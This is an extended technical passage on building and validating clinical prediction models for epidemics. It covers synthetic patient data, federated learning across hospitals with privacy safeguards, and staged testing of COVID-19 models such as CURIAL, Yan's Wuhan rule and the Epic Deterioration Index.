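Sharing synthetic data can also expose patients' private information. If a file of 40 patients includes one pregnant woman, a generator fitted to it may reproduce her record almost exactly. Releasing only totals over many patients, as Gabriel and colleagues did, lowers that risk but loses any relationship between variables that the totals do not include.

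Synthetic patients cannot replace missing evidence about the disease. Suppose a file of 40 Ebola patients includes ten who bled, eight of whom died. The death rate among bleeding patients is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 97%. A generator fitted to the file then produces 10,000 patients, of whom 2,500 bled and 2,000 of those died. The rate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to 78% to 82%. If the true rate is 55%, the larger file gives a precise but wrong estimate. Generating more patients reduces only the random error in copying the original 40, not the error from chance in which patients were in the original file.

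Information theory has a general form of this result, the data-processing inequality:

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D)

Here θ is the truth about the disease, D the real records and S the synthetic ones, and I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. If the generator uses only D, then S cannot contain more information about θ than D does. A generator can add information if it also draws on outside knowledge, such as records of the Zaire species. But the team is then relying on data from another disease, with all the risks that brings, and calling the data "synthetic" hides where the information came from. TabPFN is similar, since the invented tables it is trained on give it assumptions about what rules usually look like, and its only facts come from the hospital's patients.

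Developers also use synthetic cases of rare groups to balance training data. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) describes how a few common findings dominate X-ray collections and training favours them over rare ones. Extra copies can give a rare finding more weight in training, but variations on images from 20 patients still show only those 20 patients.

Balancing also distorts the predicted risks. If 50 of 1,000 people at an Ebola centre are infected and a developer adds 900 synthetic infected patients to equalise the groups, the odds of infection in the training data rise 19-fold. A person with a true risk of 10% then gets a prediction of about 68%. In a logistic regression, the developer can correct this by subtracting the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94, from each patient's predicted log-odds, but must know how many synthetic patients were added.

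The test set should contain only data from real patients, even if the training data include synthetic cases. A model trained and tested on the output of one generator can score well by learning patterns specific to that generator, much as the X-ray networks learned to recognise the hospital.

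## Combining data from many hospitals

All the new COVID-19 models that Gupta and colleagues tested in London came from single hospitals, and half of the new models in the Wynants review were trained on 414 patients or fewer. A ten-parameter model of Ebola deaths needs 849 patients, which ten hospitals with 100 patients each could exceed together. They can do so by copying their records into one file, exchanging results, or training one model together while each keeps its own records.

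### What leaves each hospital

A central repository is the easiest arrangement for the modeller. The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which the US National Institutes of Health set up in 2020, takes copies of patient records from hospitals across the United States and converts them to one format. Approved researchers analyse the records inside a secure system. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) collects chest X-rays and CT scans in a similar way. Developers can download most of its images, and it holds back the rest for independent tests.

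When data from all the hospitals are stored in one place, a researcher can search for duplicates, check whether a hospital supplied only positive cases, and change the analysis after seeing the first results. But every hospital has to hand over a copy of its data, and a single security failure could expose patient records from all of them.

*International comparisons of laboratory values from the 4CE collaborative* (Weber, Hong and colleagues, 2022) covers 39,969 COVID-19 patients from 284 hospitals in France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The hospitals formed 16 sites in the 4CE consortium. Each site put its records into the same three tables, ran the same analysis behind its own firewall, and sent only the results to a coordinating team. Models based on nine routine blood tests, age, other demographic data and existing illnesses predicted death within a week with an average AUROC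 of 0.79.

The sites also tested each other's models. Models from large sites performed best elsewhere, and one French site's model did about as well as, or better than, the models other sites had trained on their own patients. A small hospital may get much of the benefit of collaboration by using a large hospital's published model. However, the sites were mostly big health systems in rich countries, and all had electronic records.

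Federated learning goes further than exchanging results, because the hospitals repeatedly improve one shared model.

| Route | What each hospital sends | Who can look at the records | What a new question requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central repository | A copy of its records or images | Approved researchers, across all hospitals | A new analysis of the same file |
| Summary statistics | Counts, coefficients and test results | Its own staff | A new script at every hospital |
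| Federated learning | Model weights, usually many times | Its own staff | A new training run with the hospitals connected |

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging:

1. A coordinating server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains the model briefly on its own patients, which changes the weights.
3. Each hospital returns its new weights and its number of patients.
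4. The server averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its patients.
5. The server sends out the average as the new starting model, and the cycle repeats, often 100 to 200 times.

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, write step 4 as

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ is the weight from hospital k, nₖ is its number of patients and n is the total. Suppose three hospitals train a regression in which one of the predictors is confusion:

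| Hospital | Patients | Share of total | Local weight for confusion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| B | 150 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| C | 800 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Shared model | 1,000 | 1 | | 0.58 |

Confusion multiplies the odds of death by 3.3 in hospital A's own model and by 1.8 in the shared model. Hospital A has almost no influence on the shared estimate. Without its data, the shared model's weight for confusion would have been 0.55, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7.

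Whether this harms hospital A's patients depends on why its weight was high. If half of its 50 patients were confused and about half died, the standard error of the weight is about 0.6, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 2.4. The 1.2 could easily be due to chance, in which case 0.58 is the better estimate. But if hospital A treats mostly elderly people, for whom confusion is more dangerous, the shared model will underestimate their risk. Fifty patients are too few to tell which explanation is right.

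Random-effects meta-analysis, which 4CE used to summarise its sites, gives small hospitals more influence because it assumes that the true value varies between hospitals. If the true weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, hospital A counts for 14% instead of 5%, and the combined weight is 0.69.

Later rounds let the hospitals correct the average. Each starts again from 0.58 and moves the weight towards the value that suits its own patients. If every hospital takes a single training step on all of its patients in each round, this is equivalent to training on the pooled records. Training longer at each hospital reduces the number of messages but lets the hospitals' models drift apart between rounds. Neural networks also need the common starting point in step 1, because two networks trained separately can store the same pattern in different weights, and averaging those weights produces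 a useless model.

### Federated models of COVID-19

The largest early test was EXAM, a network that predicted how much breathing support an emergency patient would need. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained it on 16,148 cases from 20 institutions on four continents. Its inputs were the patient's first chest X-ray, vital signs, blood tests and age. The score it predicted ranged from 0 for a patient breathing ordinary air to 0.75 for one on a ventilator and 1 for one who had died.

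For predictions 24 hours ahead, models that each institution trained alone had an average AUROC of 0.795 on its own patients and 0.667 on patients from all the institutions. The shared model reached 0.920. It averaged 0.944 at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training.

The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site. After the split into training and test data, the smallest site had about 17 cases for training, too few for a neural network that reads X-rays, so the comparison with locally trained models favors federation. A regression on age and oxygen saturation would have been a fairer local model, but the study did not test one. The three Massachusetts hospitals also came under the same ethics board as five of the training hospitals, so they were less independent than a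 hospital in another country would have been.

CURIAL, a British screening test, predicts from vital signs and routine blood tests whether an emergency patient has COVID-19. Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, posted a Raspberry Pi, a computer costing £45 to £85, to each of four hospital groups with the software already installed. Three groups trained the model for 150 rounds, using 130,941 patients, 1,772 of them infected. These are the AUROCs for patients admitted in the second wave:

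| Model | Oxford, trained alone | Oxford, federated | Portsmouth, trained alone | Portsmouth, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The fourth group, Bedfordshire, only tested the finished network, which scored 0.917 there.

The local models may have been so weak because they had too little training, in which case part of the gain from federation would have come from training longer. Soltan and colleagues describe the local models as the ones trained before federation began, and the regression went through the data only five times in each round. Small samples cannot easily explain the weakness, because Oxford had 816 infected patients and ten matched uninfected patients for each, which is plenty for a regression with 27 predictors. An earlier CURIAL model, for which the hospitals had sent their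 data to Oxford, scored 0.881 in Bedfordshire with a different algorithm, so federation at least did not reduce accuracy.

The headline gains in EXAM and CURIAL are not comparable because EXAM's 16% is a relative gain, from 0.795 to 0.920, while CURIAL's 27.6% is an absolute gain of 0.276 in AUROC. CURIAL's relative gain was about 46%.

Vaid, Jaladanki and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction*, also trained a model on pooled records, which shows how much federation loses compared with a central file. They predicted death within seven days for 4,029 COVID-19 patients at five hospitals of one New York health system. The AUROCs below are for lasso regression:

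| Hospital | Patients | Deaths | Trained alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 611 | 148 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Queens | 540 | 124 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 1,644 | 118 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Morningside | 749 | 93 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| West | 485 | 27 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The gain from federation depended more on a hospital's number of deaths than on its number of patients. West had the fewest deaths, and its AUC rose from worse than chance to 0.80. Brooklyn had the most deaths and gained nothing. Pooling the data beat federation at every hospital, by 0.02 to 0.04. When the model was a neural network instead, federation beat local training at all five hospitals and pooling at two, but Vaid and colleagues suspect that they tuned the pooled network badly.

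Federation can also help when a hospital has only a handful of patients, if each patient supplies many examples. *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* (Dou, So and colleagues, 2021) studied 132 infected patients at seven centres. Three Hong Kong hospitals, with 7, 65 and 3 patients, trained a network to draw boxes around damaged areas of lung. The network had already learned to find other lesions in a large public collection. Each patient's scan consists of many slices, so even the third hospital, with two patients in its training set, supplied 521 marked slices.

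The federated network did no better on patients in Hong Kong than one trained only at the largest hospital (AUROC 0.953 against 0.954). It was the best of the six approaches in the three larger outside groups, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.920 in two Chinese groups of only ten patients each and 0.882 in a German group. Everyone in the study had COVID-19, so the network measures the extent of lung damage and cannot diagnose the disease.

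### Which hospitals gain

Wichmann and colleagues compared federated and local models on 17,022 patients at 21 hospitals across Brazil. On average, federation raised the AUROC by 0.060 for a neural network, 0.053 for a random forest and only 0.002 for logistic regression. Much of the benefit of federation therefore comes from making methods that need a lot of data usable at hospitals where a simple method would otherwise have worked better.

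The gains were largest at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the smallest, which had 86, the random forest's AUROC rose by 0.37 (interval 0.09 to 0.63). At most hospitals, the interval included zero, and at one the federated neural network was worse than the local one by 0.088. The random forest needed only one exchange, because each hospital grew a share of the 550 trees in proportion to its number of patients (about three trees at the hospital with 86) and the server combined them into one forest.

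In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026) used records of 22,234 people starting HIV treatment at six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. They simulated a federation by splitting already pooled data by site. For predicting tuberculosis within a year, the average AUROC was 0.831 for local models, 0.844 for the best federated method and 0.848 for the best pooled one. Across four outcomes, federation raised AUROC by 0.008 to 0.019 over local models.

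Haiti, with 13,456 patients, gained almost nothing from federated training. It had enough data of its own, and its epidemic differs from the others, with much higher HIV prevalence and fewer treatment resources. Mexico and the two Honduran sites gained more, though the Honduran sites, with 382 and 283 patients, gained very different amounts from each other. Jackson and colleagues then made artificial hospitals from the Brazilian records and increased the differences between them. As the differences grew, the federated models became worse, until local models were preferable.

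One remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the shared model on each hospital's own patients, as in transfer learning. In the HIV study, this helped with three of the four outcomes. For CURIAL, it changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, probably because the English hospitals were already similar.

The time at which a hospital joins also matters. Kempter, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing pandemic surveillance and testing*, imitated the start of a pandemic with blood tests from 3,528 German patients, 2,581 of whom had COVID-19. They divided the patients among two, four or six simulated hospitals, gave each hospital 100 patients at a time, and retrained the models at every step. Their measure was Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. By their figures, a rapid antigen test scores 0.60 and a laboratory PCR test 0.82.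 These are the results for six hospitals with the same mix of patients:

| Patients per hospital | Federated averaging | FedYogi | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 470 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

FedYogi is a variant in which the server adjusts its step size for each weight based on earlier rounds. Plain averaging learned slowly, probably because each hospital with 100 patients made about 13 small updates per round, while the pooled model made 75 in one pass through its 600 patients. The federated methods mostly beat models trained at one hospital. But with only two hospitals, each holding over a thousand patients by the end, the local models came close to the pooled one. Kempter and colleagues conclude that federation is most useful at the start of a pandemic and that hospitals with plenty of data can later rely on their own.

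Their simulation also included a run in which federated training failed almost completely. One of the six hospitals held 1,439 patients, about half of the training data, and 99.4% of them were infected. A model trained there learns to classify everyone as infected, and this hospital outweighed the other five in the average. Federated averaging ended with a Youden's index of 0.01 and FedYogi with 0.03, while the pooled model scored 0.73 on the same patients. A registry that enrols only confirmed cases, or an Ebola ward, would have the same effect. To detect this problem before training begins, the server needs only each hospital's counts of positive and negative patients.

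### Unlike measurements and labels

Hospitals have to agree on what each column means before they can combine their data. Soltan and colleagues gave every hospital group a data dictionary with names, units and rules for out-of-range values. 4CE gave its sites one standard code per blood test, but the sites often found that their own systems used several codes for the same test. A script then compared each site's values with the other sites' values, and staff corrected those that were implausibly high or low.

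EXAM did little of this. If a hospital never recorded a measurement, the software gave all of that hospital's patients the average from the Boston hospitals. The outcome was also inconsistent, because early in the pandemic many patients received high-flow oxygen as a precaution. A model trained on such records partly learns each hospital's practices. In the HIV study, Haiti and both Honduran sites had not routinely recorded cancers, so they could not be included in that part. An Ebola federation would have the same problem with Ct values, which differed by several cycles between West African laboratories.

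A common data model makes hospital data easier to combine by giving every participant the same tables and codes. According to *Global approaches to infectious disease surveillance and modeling* (2026), the OHDSI network uses one across more than 450 databases that cover nearly 8% of the world's population. Its members can run the same study across these databases, but the network has no central coordination for the repeated exchanges that federated learning needs. A common data model also cannot fill in measurements that were never taken.

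Faults are harder to find when nobody can see all the records. Dayan and colleagues could investigate EXAM's errors at one hospital but lacked the information to do so at most others. Soltan and colleagues had to choose their subgroup analyses in advance. DeGrave and colleagues compared images from different sources to discover that X-ray networks recognised left-right markers, a fault that would have been difficult to find in a federation.

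### What an update can reveal

Keeping records inside the hospital does not guarantee that patient information stays there. Suppose a hospital updates a logistic regression with one patient. Each weight changes by

η × (y − p) × x

where x is the patient's value for that predictor, y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted risk, and η is the size of the step. For the intercept, x is always 1. If η is 0.1 and the patient died with a predicted risk of 40%, the intercept rises by 0.06. If the weight for age in decades rises by 0.42, anyone who sees the update can divide 0.42 by 0.06 and learn that the patient was 70. The same division reveals every other measurement, and the positive sign reveals the death.

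An update based on hundreds of patients mixes their values, which makes it much harder to recover any one patient's data. The risk is greatest when a model has many more weights than the hospital has patients, as image networks usually do. Dayan and colleagues cite work in which researchers reconstructed training images from updates. CURIAL's network had about 300 weights and thousands of training patients at each hospital group, so Soltan and colleagues judged the risk low.

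Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the example with three hospitals, let A and B share 5.1, A and C share −2.4, and B and C share 0.9. Hospital A sends 0.06 + 5.1 − 2.4 = 2.76, B sends 0.12 − 5.1 + 0.9 = −4.08, and C sends 0.40 + 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.90. Each number is meaningless on its own, but they add up to 0.58, the sum of the original contributions. The method needs at least three hospitals, since with two, either could subtract its own contribution from the total to find the other's. It also doesn't limit what the finished model reveals.

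Differential privacy adds random noise to the updates, which limits what anyone can infer about one patient but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Dayan and colleagues also tried sending only the largest quarter of the weight changes, and the model performed about as well. That reduces what an eavesdropper sees but doesn't guarantee privacy, because the largest changes may be the most revealing. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up numbers it cannot read. It preserves accuracy but makes messages larger and training slower.

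### Contracts and rules

Federation does not remove the paperwork either. EXAM's institutions went through 16 separate ethics reviews. The organisers, led by the chip maker NVIDIA, recruited hospitals from March to May 2020, began preparing data in June, added the last group of patients in September and released the model at the end of October. The whole process took about seven months, which was fast for 20 institutions. In the CURIAL study, finding the right technical and governance staff at each hospital was also difficult, and one site's security team received sample messages to show that they contained no patient records.

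Kempter and colleagues recommend that hospitals settle their partnerships and the legal and ethical terms before the next pandemic. The agreement can name the permitted uses, the data fields and who may approve new questions, and leave the name of the disease blank. A yearly rehearsal with influenza patients' data would show whether the connections between hospitals still work.

Hospitals will not soon be able to rely on official rules to do this for them. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, requires each country to host its health data and control access to them. National bodies will issue permits, and researchers will work inside secure systems and take out only anonymous results. Most of the provisions on research apply from March 2029, so in late 2026 European hospitals still depend on general data protection law, national rules and their own ethics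 committees. Even then, a national body will normally have three months to decide on an application. That is slow for an outbreak like the Bundibugyo one in the DRC, where the case total passed 2,000 within three months of the first confirmed cases.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, barely covers clinical records. Its sharing system is for pathogen samples and genetic sequences, which countries provide in return for a share of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Member states left the details to an annex, which they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Even then, it would give a hospital in Bunia no legal basis for sending patient records to Kampala. Governments also have reasons to withhold them, since reports of an outbreak can reduce a country's travel and trade.

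### An outbreak in two provinces

Federated learning cannot supply patients whom no hospital has seen. If a federated average had weighted Ituri and North Kivu by their Bundibugyo cases confirmed by 10 July, Ituri would have had 91% of the weight, and the model for North Kivu would have been little more than Ituri's model. Treatment centres that keep notes on paper could not have joined. A cheap computer like CURIAL's provides enough processing power, but somebody still has to type in the records, and the connection has to last through dozens of training rounds. Soltan and colleagues had to restart training after connections dropped in English hospitals.

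For the DRC, a central file is probably the better choice. Nearly all the patients are in one country, under one health ministry, and the national laboratory already receives results from all the affected provinces. Federation would make more sense across borders, but in early July Uganda had 20 patients and France had one. A model update from the French hospital would have effectively disclosed that patient's record. Summary tables are not safe at that size either. Vaid and colleagues left out every count below ten to protect privacy, and that rule would have removed Uganda's two deaths.

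Jackson and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for places with few resources, in which a statistician at each site runs the analysis and sends the results once or a few times. For a Bundibugyo model, the Ugandan team could apply the DRC's formula to its own patients and report only the total numbers of predicted and actual deaths. A comparison of only twenty patients would prove very little, but any district the virus reached next could run the same short script.

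## Testing the model in stages

Internal validation estimates how well a model would perform on more patients of the same kind, but in practice the patients always differ somewhat. They fall ill later, some go to other hospitals, and their doctors may change the treatment because of the prediction. Testing in stages introduces these differences one at a time. The early stages cost little and put no patient at risk, so they should eliminate bad models before the expensive stages begin.

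| Stage | Question | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients, same hospital | Does the model still work a few weeks or months on? | Predictors and outcomes of patients admitted after the last training patient |
| Patients elsewhere | Does it survive other patients, laboratories and habits of care? | The same records from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live data, in time for the decision? | A live feed of measurements, with every prediction stored and hidden from clinicians |
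| Supervised use by a few clinicians | Do clinicians understand the prediction, and what do they do with it? | A note of each prediction, the decision that followed and the reason |
| Randomised trial | Are patients better off? | Outcomes of patients whose clinicians saw the prediction and of similar patients whose clinicians did not |

### Later patients at the same hospital

CURIAL, a British test that screens emergency patients for COVID-19, went through the first three stages in order. *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang et al., 2022) describes two versions. CURIAL-Lab uses vital signs and routine blood tests, while CURIAL-Rapide uses only vital signs and a full blood count, which a small bedside machine can produce in ten minutes. The researchers trained both on 701 infected patients from the first wave in Oxford and 114,957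 emergency visits from before the pandemic, when patients could not have had the disease.

They then tested both versions on 22,857 patients who came to the Oxford hospitals between October 2020 and early March 2021, 2,012 of whom were infected. The AUROC was 0.878 for CURIAL-Lab and 0.843 for CURIAL-Rapide. But at a threshold that the researchers had set to catch 80% of infected patients, CURIAL-Lab caught only 73% and CURIAL-Rapide only 75%.

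A model should go on to the next stage if it ranks later patients better than the simplest alternative and needs only a small correction to its predicted risks or threshold. If age or a single blood value ranks them as well, work on the model should stop and the hospital should use that instead. Passing is weak evidence, though, because a fault in how staff collected the data will usually affect both the training patients and the later ones.

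### How the Wuhan rule failed

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 patients in Wuhan. They reported that three markers predicted death more than ten days in advance with more than 90% accuracy: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), C-reactive protein and the share of white blood cells that are lymphocytes.

Under the resulting rule, a patient with an LDH of 365 units per litre or more will probably die. Below that level, the patient will probably survive if C-reactive protein is under 41.2 mg/L or lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white cells, and will otherwise probably die.

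The rule had been more than 90% accurate in a test on 110 further patients, 13 of whom died. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 97 of the 110, or 88%, so the rule's accuracy was less impressive than it sounded.

*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) compares the rule with an age-only model on public data from three countries. The Chinese data come from the Wuhan patients on whom Yan's team developed the rule, so only the Dutch and French rows are external tests.

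| Patients | Died | Median LDH, survivors | Median LDH, deaths | AUROC, Yan's rule | AUROC, age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 344 | 154 (45%) | 251 | 558 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Netherlands, 305 | 61 (20%) | 314 | 443 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| France, 116 | 42 (36%) | 389 | 493 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Differences in LDH explain much of the failure. In Wuhan, three quarters of the survivors had an LDH of 312 or less and three quarters of those who died had 420 or more, so a cut-off of 365 separated the groups almost cleanly. In the Netherlands, more than a quarter of the survivors were above the cut-off. In the French intensive care data, the median survivor was above it, so the rule predicted death for more than half of the patients who lived. The median share of lymphocytes was also 9% in both the French patients who died and those who survived. Everyone in intensive care is very ill, so markers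 that distinguish mild cases from severe ones are less useful there for predicting who will die.

The Wuhan groups probably looked so different mainly because of when the blood samples were taken. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, point out that Yan's team trained the rule on each patient's final sample. The markers are at their worst shortly before death and close to normal shortly before discharge. Doctors need the prediction at admission, when the two groups still resemble each other, and at that point the rule's AUROC in London was only 0.58. The claim of ten days' notice has a related weakness, because Yan's team counted the days backwards from death or discharge, a date doctors don't know in advance. Testing the rule on 110 patients could not expose these problems because the team used their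 final samples too.

Some of the gap between the rule and age is an artefact of the rule's yes-or-no output. The rule cannot rank two patients on the same side of its cut-off, as age can, and this lowers its AUROC. But the rule had the same limitation in Wuhan and outperformed age there.

Refitting the three markers to new patients did not produce a good model either. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* (Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues, 2022) combined the markers with age and sex in a model developed on only 30 Italian COVID-19 patients. The model's AUROC was 0.60 among 62 critically ill Italians, 24 of whom died.

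Other models had the same problem as Yan's rule. In *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19*, El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues (2020) applied four mortality models from China to 1,634 American veterans, 29% of whom died. The AUROCs fell from 0.77–0.92 in the original studies to 0.63–0.72. One model overestimated the risk at every level, two overestimated it for high-risk patients, and one underestimated it for low-risk patients and overestimated it for high-risk ones. The veterans were 95% male, which made the test a hard one, but a hospital choosing a model in April 2020 would have had no better evidence.

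Bai and colleagues tested their own model abroad and got better results, though these are hard to interpret. They trained it on admission samples from 1,352 Wuhan patients and reported an AUROC of 0.99. The German test group, from Würzburg, lacked data on one of the model's five markers, so the researchers tried combinations of the other four. The best combination reached an accuracy of 97% and an AUROC of 0.86, and LDH alone also reached 0.86. Only nine of the 81 German patients died, so the 95% interval for the AUROC is wide, from about 0.72 to 0.99. A model trained on admission samples may well transfer better than one trained on final samples, but nine deaths are too few to confirm this.

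### One question from Texas to Taipei

External tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. Tay, Yen and colleagues trained three models on 580 patients who came to an emergency department in Texas in spring 2020 with suspected COVID-19. They tested the models a year later on 946 patients in Taipei, 180 of whom were infected. The models used only information a triage nurse can collect, such as age, temperature, symptoms and contact with a known case. The best model had an AUROC of 0.785.

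Ranking patients that well on another continent after a year is respectable, although the researchers chose one training setting by its results on the Taipei patients, which slightly inflates the figure. But 59% of the infected patients in Taipei reported contact with a case, compared with 15% of the others. The AUROC of a yes-or-no predictor is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so that question alone scores about 0.72. The researchers did not compare the model with this question. A nurse at an Ebola centre would need to know how much the model improves on the question to judge whether it is worth the extra data entry.

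### CURIAL at four hospital groups

The second stage for CURIAL covered 49,366 emergency admissions in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. Soltan and colleagues had set the threshold in Oxford to catch 90% of infected patients. CURIAL-Lab's AUROC was similar across the three groups, at 0.858 to 0.881, but its sensitivity was 84.1% in Portsmouth and 74.3% in Bedfordshire. It missed 37 of the 144 infected patients in Bedfordshire, compared with the 14 expected at the planned sensitivity. Specificity was correspondingly higher in Bedfordshire, at 84.8% compared with 71.3% in Portsmouth. Bedfordshire had used different confirmatory tests, which may explain part of the difference.

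Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, then examined how a hospital should use a model trained elsewhere. They trained a small neural network at each of the four hospital groups and applied it to the other three. They either used the network unchanged, kept it but reset the threshold on local patients to aim for a sensitivity of 85%, or continued training it on local patients. The table gives the average over the models from the other groups.

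| Hospital group | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, retrained | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.866 | 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 86% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.915 | 0.925 |

For a hospital in the first weeks of an outbreak, resetting the model's threshold is a better first step than retraining, because it needs far fewer local patients and no access to the model's internals. Yang and colleagues recommend retraining, which gave the best AUROC everywhere, but the gain was at most 0.02. Resetting the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, but it did about as well as retraining in sensitivity.

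The threshold for Bedfordshire was based on 30 infected patients. If a threshold catches 85% of 30 patients, the true figure could be from about 68% to 94%, so the hospital should check the threshold again as cases accumulate. The experiment was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers rescaled each blood value using the average and spread of the whole test group, which a hospital receiving its first patients does not know.

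A model can leave this stage if it still ranks patients well in at least two outside places and a new threshold or intercept corrects the remaining errors. If every hospital needs new weights, the hospitals know which predictors to collect but don't have a model they can share.

### A silent trial in an emergency department

Old records contain values that staff entered hours late or corrected afterwards. A silent trial runs the model on live data without showing doctors its predictions, so it reveals the gaps, delays and broken connections in the feed. It also gives an unbiased test, because doctors can't act on the predictions.

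Soltan and colleagues tested CURIAL-Rapide at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford from February to May 2021. Staff used the bedside blood analyser for 520 patients, and doctors saw the blood counts but not the model's predictions. The predictions were ready 45 minutes after arrival, compared with 61 minutes for a rapid antigen test and more than seven and a half hours for a laboratory PCR test.

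The accuracy results were much less certain. The researchers had planned for 15% of patients to have COVID-19, but the wave was ending and only ten of 436 tested patients (2.3%) did. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% (interval 52.9% to 97.8%) corresponds to detecting seven of eight infected patients, so the calculation seems to leave out two of the ten. On the same basis, the doctors detected six of eight and the antigen test four. The trial would have needed about 2,700 people to reach the planned number of infected patients.

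Two of the more encouraging figures should be interpreted cautiously. The negative predictive value (the share of patients the model cleared who were truly uninfected) was 99.7%, but so few patients were infected that a tool that cleared everybody would have scored 97.7%. The researchers also report that CURIAL-Rapide would have cleared 31 of 53 uninfected patients whom doctors had sent to the area for suspected cases. Based on their published percentages, however, the model raised about 52 false alarms, so it would also have sent about 30 other uninfected patients there. Staff could reduce the total number of uninfected patients isolated only by limiting isolation to patients flagged by both the doctor and the model, which would risk missing infections.

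A silent trial can also show whether the patients a model scores as lowest-risk really are at low risk. *A 12-hospital prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support prognostic algorithm* reports a real-time test of a COVID-19 severity model on 2,174 patients, with an AUROC of 0.85. In the lowest-scoring fifth of patients, nobody died or needed intensive care or a ventilator, while 22% of the highest-scoring fifth died. Because the lowest-scoring group had only about 435 people, its true death rate could be as high as 0.7%, but the score could still help a doctor decide whom to send home.

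The team should give the model to clinicians if its predictions arrive before the decision for nearly all patients and it is as accurate as it was in earlier tests. If staff cannot supply the measurements in time, the team should simplify the model or abandon it.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

Many American hospitals use records software from Epic that includes the Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 for an inpatient's risk of getting worse. Epic developed the index before the pandemic on patients with other illnesses. In April 2020 the medical news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using it for COVID-19 patients while many of them were still trying to find out whether it worked for that disease.

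Later that year, Singh, Valley and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the index on 392 hospital stays of patients with COVID-19, 103 of which ended in death or involved a ventilator or intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.79, close to what NEWS2 had reached in London. At a high threshold, the index flagged about one patient in seven. Three quarters of those patients deteriorated, but they made up only 39% of all who did.

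The index was a reasonable score, and a hospital that used it to pick out a few patients for extra attention probably did no harm. A hospital that became less watchful of everyone below the high threshold would have overlooked more than 60 of the 103. In April no hospital could tell whether its use of the index was harmless or was causing it to miss patients. Each hospital was already generating the scores, so it could have hidden them for a few weeks and then compared them with outcomes. Outsiders also could not work out in advance how the index would behave, because its formula is proprietary.

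### The New York University model, from review to trial

Razavian, Major and colleagues (2020), in *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, first asked which prediction would change a decision at New York University's four hospitals. A diagnostic model was no longer useful once tests were quick. A general model of deterioration was already running, and intensive-care beds were so scarce that only patients in immediate need got one. Sending patients home safely would free beds without extra staff, so the team predicted a favourable outcome, defined as 96 hours without death, intensive care, heavy oxygen support or a return to hospital.

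The researchers used 3,345 admissions from March and April 2020, and reduced a complex model with 65 variables to a logistic regression on 13 measurements that did almost as well. The simpler model's AUROC on held-out patients was 0.95. That figure included patients already receiving heavy oxygen support, who were easy to classify because needing it was one of the unfavourable outcomes, and who were not being considered for discharge. Among the other patients, for whom the prediction mattered, the AUROC was 0.78.

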